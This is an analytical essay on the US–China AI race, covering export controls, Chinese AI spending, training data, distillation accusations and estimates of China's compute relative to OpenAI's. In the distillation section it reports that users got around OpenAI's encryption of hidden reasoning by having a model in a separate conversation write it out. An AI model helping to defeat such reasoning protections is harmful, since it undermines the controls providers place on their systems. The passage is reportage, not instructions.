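People who think the labs have adapted have two good replies. One is that publishing helps Chinese labs more than it helps American ones, because it lets them share the work of research. K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and improves on the method DeepSeek used in V3 to spread work evenly among experts. V4, in turn, uses Muon, a training method that Moonshot had used on K2. A lab that can run only a tenth as many experiments as its American rival gains a lot if four or five other labs publish their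 results. Sharing results partly makes up for the division of China's chips among many companies, which Lambert and Liang both saw as a weakness.

The other reply is that Chinese labs don't need to match American ones. Graylin argues that the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one with the best model, and that Chinese companies are spreading "good enough" models at a very large scale. He says that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones. By his argument, Chinese labs only need to be efficient enough to keep their models cheap and not too far behind.

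Chinese models are cheaper, but their price advantage may be shrinking at the top of the market. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 costs half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a web research test, and 38% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one of Moonshot's own coding tests. Prices are also only a rough guide to efficiency, because they depend on each company's profit margin.

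### Whether the controls have backfired

Graylin's case against the controls rests partly on timing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its controls. Exponential View's estimate of the gap is much larger. He describes DeepSeek's efficiency breakthroughs as innovations "born of constraint" and, like Chan, thinks the controls have sped up China's drive to make its own chips. He says they have also shrunk the market for American and allied chip companies, and that Washington will have less to bargain with as China depends less on American technology. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) likewise says that Chinese policymakers now have a strong incentive to pursue cheaper, more efficient computing and self-reliance in chips.

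The shortage plausibly made Chinese labs work harder on efficiency, since they had to get more out of the chips they had. But labs with plenty of chips also benefit from using them efficiently, so Chinese labs would probably have developed some of these methods without the controls. The narrowing gap doesn't settle the question either, because Chinese labs might have caught up faster without the controls.

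Good Chinese models are also weaker evidence against the controls than they may seem. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run. It compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them or sell them as widely. Moonshot's trouble serving K3's users fits this description.

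Graylin writes in the conference account that the controls "impose measurable costs" and that Chinese labs haven't cleanly got around them at the frontier. But he argues that adaptation is now part of how the industry works, so each new restriction slows Chinese labs less than the last one did, while doing more damage to trust in the US and to its companies' sales. Critics of the controls add that Chinese labs will still know how to work with fewer chips if the US changes its rules, which it can do at any time.

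People who favour the controls reply that the policy is meant to slow Chinese labs down, so it is working if their engineers spend months adapting models to weaker chips. However, this may take less time as AI takes over some of the work. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In one test, K3 cut the running time of an important DeepSeek kernel by 55%. This helps Chinese labs adapt to their chips, but it may not help them catch up, because American labs have models that can do the same work.

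More basically, better methods raise a lab's capacity but don't reduce what it stands to lose from tighter controls. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and its new methods let it do the work that used to take 50,000. If the US then deprives it of half its chips, it loses half its capacity, just as it would have without the new methods. In absolute terms it loses more, because each chip now does more work.

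Graylin reports that Chinese labs still train their leading models largely on advanced foreign chips, in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell line, that they use through partners abroad. This access was a large part of how the labs coped when he wrote, before the US restricted overseas rental in November 2026. His claim that further tightening would achieve little therefore depends less on clever model design than on whether the labs can replace the chips they lose to new rules.

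## The view that money, data and access to American models matter as much

Even without US export controls, Chinese labs would have to pay for chips, and they have far less money than their American rivals. They also earn less from their models and find little good training data for sale. American companies try to stop them from training on American models' answers. Some analysts think these limits matter as much as the chip shortage. Logan Wright, who co-wrote a report on Chinese AI finance for the research firm Rhodium Group, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

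### How much Chinese companies spend

UBS analysts estimated that China's internet leaders had about $57 billion in capital spending in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their US peers spent, according to Mint. Spending has risen sharply since then, but estimates for 2026 vary because they cover different companies. Bloomberg expects leading internet companies to spend nearly $66 billion, according to 世界新聞網's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體*. Rhodium expects 13 listed companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure, about double the 2025 level. ByteDance alone has discussed spending up to US$70 billion, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

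| Companies | Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet leaders (UBS) | 2025 | about $57 billion |
| China's leading internet companies (Bloomberg) | 2026 | nearly $66 billion |
| ByteDance alone | 2026 | up to $70 billion |
| 13 listed Chinese companies, AI infrastructure only (Rhodium) | 2026 | $139 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 | up to $725 billion |

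Bloomberg's total is smaller than ByteDance's possible budget, so it almost certainly leaves ByteDance out, probably because the company isn't publicly traded. Bloomberg's total and ByteDance's possible budget add up to about $136 billion, or 19% of what the four American companies plan to spend. That fits Rhodium's estimate that China's AI build-out is 15–20% of the American level. Rhodium's own figure of $139 billion may also leave ByteDance out. If so, the full Chinese total could be nearer $210 billion. But the American total covers only four companies, and ByteDance revises its plans at least every quarter.

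Chinese companies spend nearly as much as American ones relative to the size of their cloud businesses. The investment bank Jefferies found that capital spending averaged 111% of cloud revenue at the big Chinese providers and 119% at the American ones over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). This suggests Chinese companies spend less in total largely because their cloud businesses are smaller.

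### What would change if the chips were on sale

If Nvidia could sell freely in China at American prices and Chinese companies kept their present budgets, which are 15–20% of American spending, they would add one chip for every five to seven that American companies added. Free sales would therefore still leave American companies with five to seven times as much compute. Justin Lin's range for the present American lead is 10 to 100 times. Money explains most of the gap if the lead is near 10 times, but the lack of chips explains most of it if the lead is near 100.

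Budgets would probably rise, though. Companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want, and ByteDance, which made about $50 billion in profit in 2025, could afford to buy more. Data centres also cost much less to build in China. Both points suggest that free sales would close more of the gap than this calculation implies.

The controls also reduce how much compute a given budget buys. Chan explains that Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines, so they make their best chips on older ones. Fewer of the chips work, and each one costs more. The controls therefore cause part of the apparent shortage of money.

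Start-ups have a more basic problem, which Chan describes as a lack of capital as well as chips. Even Liang Wenfeng, who blames China's lag on compute, pointed to money when he said that DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models", according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). The four American companies plan to spend as much as DeepSeek raised, $7.4 billion, about every four days.

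Chinese start-ups also have fewer ways to raise money. Graylin and colleagues report that Shanghai's STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies but values them well below comparable companies abroad. Beijing is reluctant to let its leading firms list overseas. Central and local governments want to buy shares in start-ups, but founders who hope to sell abroad often refuse because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

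State money is also the main reason to doubt that finance would hold China back for long. The Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, and Graylin says the company's valuation depends partly on the expectation that the state will support it. Chris McGuire's view is that the state would have paid for giant data centres without the controls. Current budgets can't be used to test this, because companies and officials set them while the controls were in force.

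### Weak revenue at home

Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion. That is less than 8% of what the 13 companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, and roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows, yet Rhodium expects the 13 companies' spending to rise by at least another 29% in 2027. Chan told The New York Times that the companies seem to be "running on a treadmill that's speeding up".

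Graylin found that text models and general assistants earn little in China, though customers there pay for video generation. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, but in May 2026 the company was still preparing to introduce subscriptions. Chinese labs increasingly depend on sales abroad. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from international customers who use its models through their own software.

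Chinese customers may not go on paying so little. Chinese companies have historically bought little software, but they do pay for cloud computing. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks AI spending is following the pattern of cloud spending more than that of software spending, though he says the labs debate this. Jefferies says Tencent and Alibaba can also earn back some of their AI spending through better advertising and shopping recommendations, which wouldn't appear as revenue from models.

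Lack of compute also reduces revenue. Moonshot and Zhipu both turned away paying customers in 2026, so more chips would have raised their revenue almost at once. For Doubao, more chips would mostly mean more free users until ByteDance starts charging. Relative to their size, start-ups that sell to programmers probably lose more revenue to the shortage than the largest consumer company does.

### The market for training data

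Post-training increasingly relies on environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and is scored automatically, such as a copy of an online shop where it must process refunds correctly. Lambert's group had heard that leading American labs pay more than $10 million for some environments and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. Chinese labs told the group that the data on sale in China was relatively poor, so it was often better to make their own. ByteDance and Alibaba can employ teams to label data, but researchers at the labs also spend a lot of time building environments themselves.

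Money alone probably doesn't explain this. Twenty environments at $10 million each would cost $200 million, less than 3% of what DeepSeek raised. The best-funded labs could pay that if good suppliers existed. That fits Liang's reported remark that neither money nor chips determines the speed of catching up on labelled data.

Chinese labs are short of only some kinds of data. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, says developers everywhere have nearly exhausted the data available for training, so American labs face that problem too. China has more data in some fields. One company told Graylin it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year. But medical records do little to help train the coding agents that many labs now sell.

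### How distillation saves compute and data

A developer can teach a model to solve hard programming problems by letting it try each one many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a test. If the model succeeds once in 50 tries, the developer pays for 50 attempts to get one solution. A stronger model might succeed on the first or second try. By training on its solutions, the developer avoids most of the failed attempts and doesn't have to pay experts to write solutions. The weaker model also learns more from each example, because it can imitate every step instead of learning only whether the final result was right.

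Distillation helps much less with pretraining, which needs far more text. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models to five Chinese developers. If each contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 950 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, about 35 times as many. A developer also needs a well-pretrained model before it can make good use of a stronger model's reasoning.

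That reasoning is the most useful material to copy, so American companies try to hide it. Some send the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next request so the model can continue its work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, some users took the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. OpenAI has since blocked one way of doing this.

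### The accusations and the denials

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs of distilling its models without permission since February. It gives totals for five of them, but these cover different periods, so the daily averages are a better comparison.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
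| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The other two labs are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company.

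Chinese companies used many of these exchanges for purposes other than copying answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build training environments. If so, American models partly made up for the poor data market that Lambert described. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and kept exchanges for training. This would also have freed some of the two companies' own chips for other work.

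OpenAI made a much smaller accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the campaign involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, that activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link. The peak came a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so the campaign can have contributed little to that model.

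Moonshot denied in July that K3's gains came from distillation. Huang credited original design work, including a training method that he said gets the same results from 20 trillion tokens as would normally take 40 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. He was responding to rumours about K3 two months before Anthropic published its report, so his denial doesn't cover the claim about customers' requests. China's commerce ministry says such accusations have no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

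The Insider also reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Anthropic's September report gives that claim little support. It says the customer requests Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model. The only attempt to distil Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised K3 for other reasons but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to press coverage of Moonshot's denial. Ball works for a rival company, so he had no obvious reason to defend K3.

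Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these developers, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence the two companies present. Still, large-scale distillation probably took place, given how detailed Anthropic's account is. How much it improved the models is much less clear. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites a Brookings observation that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to American performance with far less compute.

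Graylin thinks critics exaggerate the importance of distillation. He says that most or all labs distil, both from their own models and from each other's, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He adds that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That shows Chinese labs can innovate, but not how much any one model gained from distilling Claude. In his account of the labs, Lambert credits careful engineering and researchers willing to do unglamorous work. He also found that most Chinese AI developers were enthusiastic users of Claude, so some of the labs' traffic may have been ordinary programming.

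V4-Flash beat its larger predecessor on most of DeepSeek's tests before post-training, which is the best evidence that distillation is only part of the explanation. Copied answers can get into pretraining data too, but they would be a small part of it. Chan, who wants the US to prevent distillation campaigns, also says they do not fully explain Chinese progress.

### Telling the limits apart

Most of these limits are hard to separate from compute. A lab with more compute could generate more of its own training examples and would need fewer of Claude's, so widespread distillation is partly a result of the chip shortage. A lack of money also makes the compute shortage worse. Lost sales leave a lab with less to spend on chips the next year, while a lab with more money could rent more chips or hire more people to build environments.

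Rental prices could help show which shortage is more severe. If chips are scarcer than money, Chinese companies should pay well above the American price for an hour on the same chip. If money is scarcer, they should pay about the same, and some chips available to them would sit idle. Zhipu's experience early in 2026 suggests that chips are scarcer, since the company raised prices and still couldn't serve all its customers properly.

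Another test is to compare rich and poor companies under the same export controls. ByteDance may nearly triple its capital spending in 2026 and has agreed to buy millions of chips from the American company Qualcomm, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek seems to have received most of its chips in the months around its funding round. Both cases suggest that a company with more money can still get more compute, even if the chips aren't the ones it would have chosen. If ByteDance's models now become much better than those from start-ups, that would support the view that money matters as much as export controls.

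The cleanest test would be for the US to allow chip sales while everything else stayed the same. Washington's decision to license the H200 might have provided one, but Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases prevented this. Chan suggests a way to separate the effects of distillation and compute. He told the broadcaster VOA that American efforts to prevent distillation should soon affect smaller updates, which depend on post-training, while limits on rented compute should affect flagship models, which need large pretraining runs. If smaller updates keep arriving on time while flagship models slip at several labs, a shortage of compute is the more likely cause. One late model, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5, isn't enough evidence, because both pressures were present when it fell behind schedule.

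## Whether OpenAI has as much compute as all of China

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about as much compute as China had within its borders, so on that basis the estimate in Williams's subtitle is roughly right. But Chinese companies also rented a lot of chips abroad, and if those count, OpenAI had between 55% and 75% of the Chinese total.

These figures are all outside estimates, and the true Chinese total could easily be a third lower or two-thirds higher. They are for the end of 2025, the date closest to the essay for which researchers have estimated both fleets, and both have grown since.

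### OpenAI's fleet

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres but not how many chips it uses. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts it into a number of chips using the power each type needs. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s.

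The result therefore depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s if it had only those chips, or the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s if it had only GB200s. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, to allow for installation. That gives about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

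Epoch checked this estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated how fast OpenAI was spending by the end of the year and divided by the rental price of a chip-hour, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods use different data, so their agreement is reassuring. The main remaining doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other building loads. If it includes those loads, the total falls to just over a million, but Epoch thinks there is only a 10% chance of this.

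The estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested these might add about 25%, or 50% at most. By September, Epoch was treating 25% as a high estimate. Adding 25% would bring OpenAI's total to about 2.1 million H100e.

The lower figure is better for judging what OpenAI can build, because OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips to its own research. Counting Microsoft's chips would also skew the comparison in OpenAI's favour, unless the Chinese total included the chips that foreign companies use to run Chinese open-weight models.

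### Chips inside China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100e, and Epoch's other figures suggest that Chinese companies owned nearly 1.2 million of it. The estimate covers Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, but not smuggled chips or computing power rented overseas.

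A few weeks later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate brings China's total to roughly 1.8 million, almost the same as OpenAI's 1.7 million. That fits the Understanding AI essay's estimate well, though no source is given in the essay's free text.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar number for chips inside China. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

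| Source of compute | Middle estimate (million H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Overseas rental | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Total without rental | 1.8 | 1.2–3.0 |

The low end of the range for the total is roughly the sum of the four low figures, and the high end is roughly the sum of the four high ones. ChinaTalk calls it a 90% range, but it is probably wider than a 90% range should be, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far off in the same direction.

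Both counts put the chips inside China at 1.8 million H100e, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because about 1.16 million of each total comes from the same Epoch data on legal imports and Huawei. Zakaria added about 200,000 for nine smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch leaves out, the largest being Alibaba's T-Head, and his smuggling estimate happens to be lower than Epoch's by a similar amount, about 210,000. Combining Epoch's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's fuller list of chipmakers gives about 2 million.

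Epoch's later work with customs records points to a similar total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there. Ten percent of 20 million H100e would again be 2 million. The data run to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, so the match is only approximate.

China's National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. Converting this figure into H100e depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a short item on a later official figure, specifies 16-bit. If the 2025 figure also uses 16-bit arithmetic,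 it equals about 1.6 million H100e, since an H100 manages about 0.99 PFLOPS at that precision.

That item is a weak source, but its reading of the figure as 16-bit arithmetic makes sense. At 8-bit, the figure would equal only about 800,000 H100e, well below the legal imports and Huawei chips that both counts include. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur have a somewhat lower estimate than the government's. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports their forecast for 2026, which implies about 1.37 million PFLOPS in 2025, or 1.4 million H100e if that is also 16-bit. It isn't clear whether either total includes smuggled chips, but both are close enough to the outside estimates to make a much larger hidden stock of chips inside China unlikely.

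### How researchers estimate smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers estimate the total by scaling up from known cases. Epoch did this in two ways. In one, it added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The middle estimate was 530,000 H100e.

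The detection rate matters most here, and it is largely a guess. Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with 25% as its middle value, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If authorities and journalists had found 100,000 chips, the total would be 1 million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

Epoch's other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Little is known about the market, so the total ranges from about 8,000 chips using both low figures to 1.8 million using both high ones. After Epoch allowed for buyers who don't use these sellers, this method gave about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch gave more weight to the first method when it combined the two.

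ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is the sum of 140,000 for 2024, estimated by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and 312,000 for 2025, estimated by Zakaria. His estimate for 2025 had been 240,000, but he raised it by 30% after a single new prosecution. About half of the difference from Epoch's total comes from the number of chips. Most of the rest comes from the type of chip, because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100e each.

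Epoch also found a mismatch between countries' trade records that is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That would buy about 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by two cases in its smuggling report. This separate evidence makes large-scale smuggling more likely, but it doesn't establish whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million H100e. China had about 1.5 million H100e within its borders at the low end of Epoch's range, a little less than OpenAI, and about 2.8 million at the high end.

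### Chips rented abroad

OpenAI rents nearly all of the hardware it uses from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. A consistent comparison should therefore count the chips that Chinese companies rent overseas as well as those inside China.

Overseas rental is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. Zakaria listed data centres abroad that Chinese companies were known or thought to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added an allowance for unreported ones. Zakaria then simulated the total many times using random values from these ranges, and the median was about 1.03 million H100e.

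Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, another Blackwell chip. That is about 37,500 H100e, so Chinese companies would have needed roughly 27 deals of that size to reach Zakaria's figure. This is plausible, since Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in South-east Asia and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years.

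Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals. For the upper one, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and removed chips that American labs already use or whose owners don't rent them out. The remaining 9 million or so are the most that Chinese companies could have rented, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000. If so, the Chinese total would be about 2.5 million even without counting the smaller chipmakers, nearly 50% more than OpenAI's. However, some of the deals she counts may have started only in 2026, so the total for the end of 2025 could be lower.

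Chinese labs could probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and other countries. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre. Engineers send in the code and training data and later collect the finished model. A reader made a similar point under the article, and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Graylin reported that Chinese labs largely train their leading models on chips they use through partners abroad, which also suggests that distance isn't a serious barrier. The rented chips may have been among the most useful that Chinese labs had for training.

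### Working back from demand

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates how much work Chinese AI does and then how many chips that work requires. He also arrives at 2.8 million H100e.

He starts with inference, which he thinks would require 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers need the most, about 50,000. He gets that figure by assuming that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI as American ones. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps need about 30,000. The 300 million people who use AI only casually need about 1,000 in total.

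For training, Corvino begins with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and adds half, because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their compute. He uses this to estimate the needs of 20 large, medium-sized and state-linked developers, then adds video models, self-driving cars and research. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

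- Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity for peaks. The inference fleet is therefore 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
- Training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which is 2,336 hours. The training fleet is therefore 298 million ÷ 2,336, or about 128,000 H100e.
- Together these make about 559,000 H100e, the smallest fleet that could do all this work.
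- Only about 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, so the full fleet is 559,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the estimate by five, using a 20% figure that Corvino took from conversations with experts and the range that others have proposed. At 10%, China's fleet would be 5.6 million H100e, about three times the size of OpenAI's. At 30%, it would be 1.9 million, only slightly larger than OpenAI's. The match with Zakaria's count is therefore weak evidence that either estimate is right, although the two authors didn't compare notes until they had finished.

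Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice. His figure of 431,000 inference chips already includes those waiting for requests, and his figure of 128,000 training chips already allows for eight idle months a year. Training uses only about 34,000 H100e when averaged over the year, so about 271,000 H100e are working at any moment across training and inference. If that is 20% of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, half his estimate.

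Official data give a much higher rate of use. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that China's computing facilities had an overall utilisation rate of 71.4% in mid-2026. Using that rate in his last step, Corvino would have estimated a fleet of about 780,000 H100e, fewer than China has acquired from Huawei and legal imports alone. So either Chinese AI does much more work than he estimates, or the ministry defines utilisation differently. Its rate covers computing facilities of every kind, and the ministry may count a chip as used once a customer has leased it.

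### How a shortage can exist alongside idle chips

Moonshot and Zhipu turned customers away, which would be hard to explain if four in five Chinese chips really were idle. Part of the explanation is that many idle chips aren't available to anyone, because they are in transit, waiting for installation, or in new data centres that are still starting up. Some of the rest are idle only at night, which doesn't help a company whose customers all use its models during the day.

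China can have a large total of compute while its leading labs are short of chips they can use, because the idle chips may also be the wrong kind or belong to someone else. Corvino thinks China may have plenty of compute for inference but too few of the better chips it needs for training. A spare H20 at Tencent or an Ascend in a local government's data centre doesn't help Moonshot unless Moonshot can rent it and adapt its software to it.

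But a rate as low as 20% would weaken the view that US export controls are the main cause of the shortage, because better management and a working rental market could free up a lot of compute. At the official rate of 71.4%, they could free up much less. Corvino's estimate is too uncertain to show which rate is closer to the truth, though the waiting lists at Moonshot and Zhipu suggest that at least the chips suitable for popular models were heavily used.

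### How the answer changes with the method

The table starts with the chips that both Epoch and ChinaTalk count, then shows the effect of each choice. A figure above 1 in the last two columns means China had more compute than OpenAI.

| What the Chinese total includes | Million H100e | Relative to OpenAI at 1.7 million | Relative to OpenAI at 2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
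| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, with a fifth not yet running | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The same, all running, but with Huawei chips at half their rated speed | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal imports, all Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| The same, plus overseas rental | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Counting overseas rental makes the largest difference and puts China clearly ahead of OpenAI. Without it, China is within about 30% of OpenAI in every row that includes smuggled chips, which is well inside the margin of error.

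The OpenAI figure is based on the capacity of working data centres, while the Chinese figure counts all delivered chips, including those not yet in use. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The table reduces the Chinese total by a fifth, in line with the three-month estimate. The right reduction for China may be smaller, since its legal purchases of the H20 stopped in April 2025 and buyers had time to install those chips. But some of China's older chips have probably worn out, and neither count allows for that.

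The row that counts Huawei's chips at half speed is only an illustration. Epoch warns that Huawei's ratings may not reflect how its chips perform in practice, and those chips make up about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese total. Smuggled chips may also deliver less than their rating in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

Measuring in H100e may understate both fleets' capacity to serve users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise by nearly 1.3 million H100e.

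OpenAI's total would rise too. About 60% of its H100e come from Blackwell chips, if its fleet has the mix Epoch assumes. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of how many requests a chip can handle when AI agents work with very long texts. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a GB300, the most powerful Blackwell system in the index, scores eight times as high as an H200. That gap is far larger than the difference in their peak speeds. In a check with Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half of the calculated output. Without similar ratings for the H20 and Ascend, it is unclear which country's fleet the H100e understates more.

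### Why equal totals would still leave Chinese labs far behind

OpenAI controls its 1.7 million H100e and can move them between projects. In China, competing companies and public bodies control the chips and use many of them for purposes other than language models. Corvino attributes about 32% of the country's compute to surveillance, military-related work, recommendation systems and uses he may have missed. Subtracting that share from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e leaves about 1.9 million. If ten labs divided that equally, each would have about 190,000, or a ninth of what OpenAI has.

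The labs don't have equal shares. A company with a fifth of the 2.8 million would have 560,000 H100e, about a third as much as OpenAI. According to the unconfirmed minutes of its investor meeting, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips in mid-2026, about 1/85 of what OpenAI had six months earlier. Justin Lin's guess that American compute exceeds China's by 10 to 100 times looks far too high for the two countries' totals, but it fairly describes the gap between OpenAI and many individual Chinese labs.

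OpenAI wasn't the only American company with a fleet of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these middle estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
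| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's total for all of China, including rented compute. Epoch tries to exclude chips that Google and Meta use for advertising and recommendations, while the Chinese total includes chips used for those purposes. The gap in compute for frontier models is therefore larger than these totals suggest.

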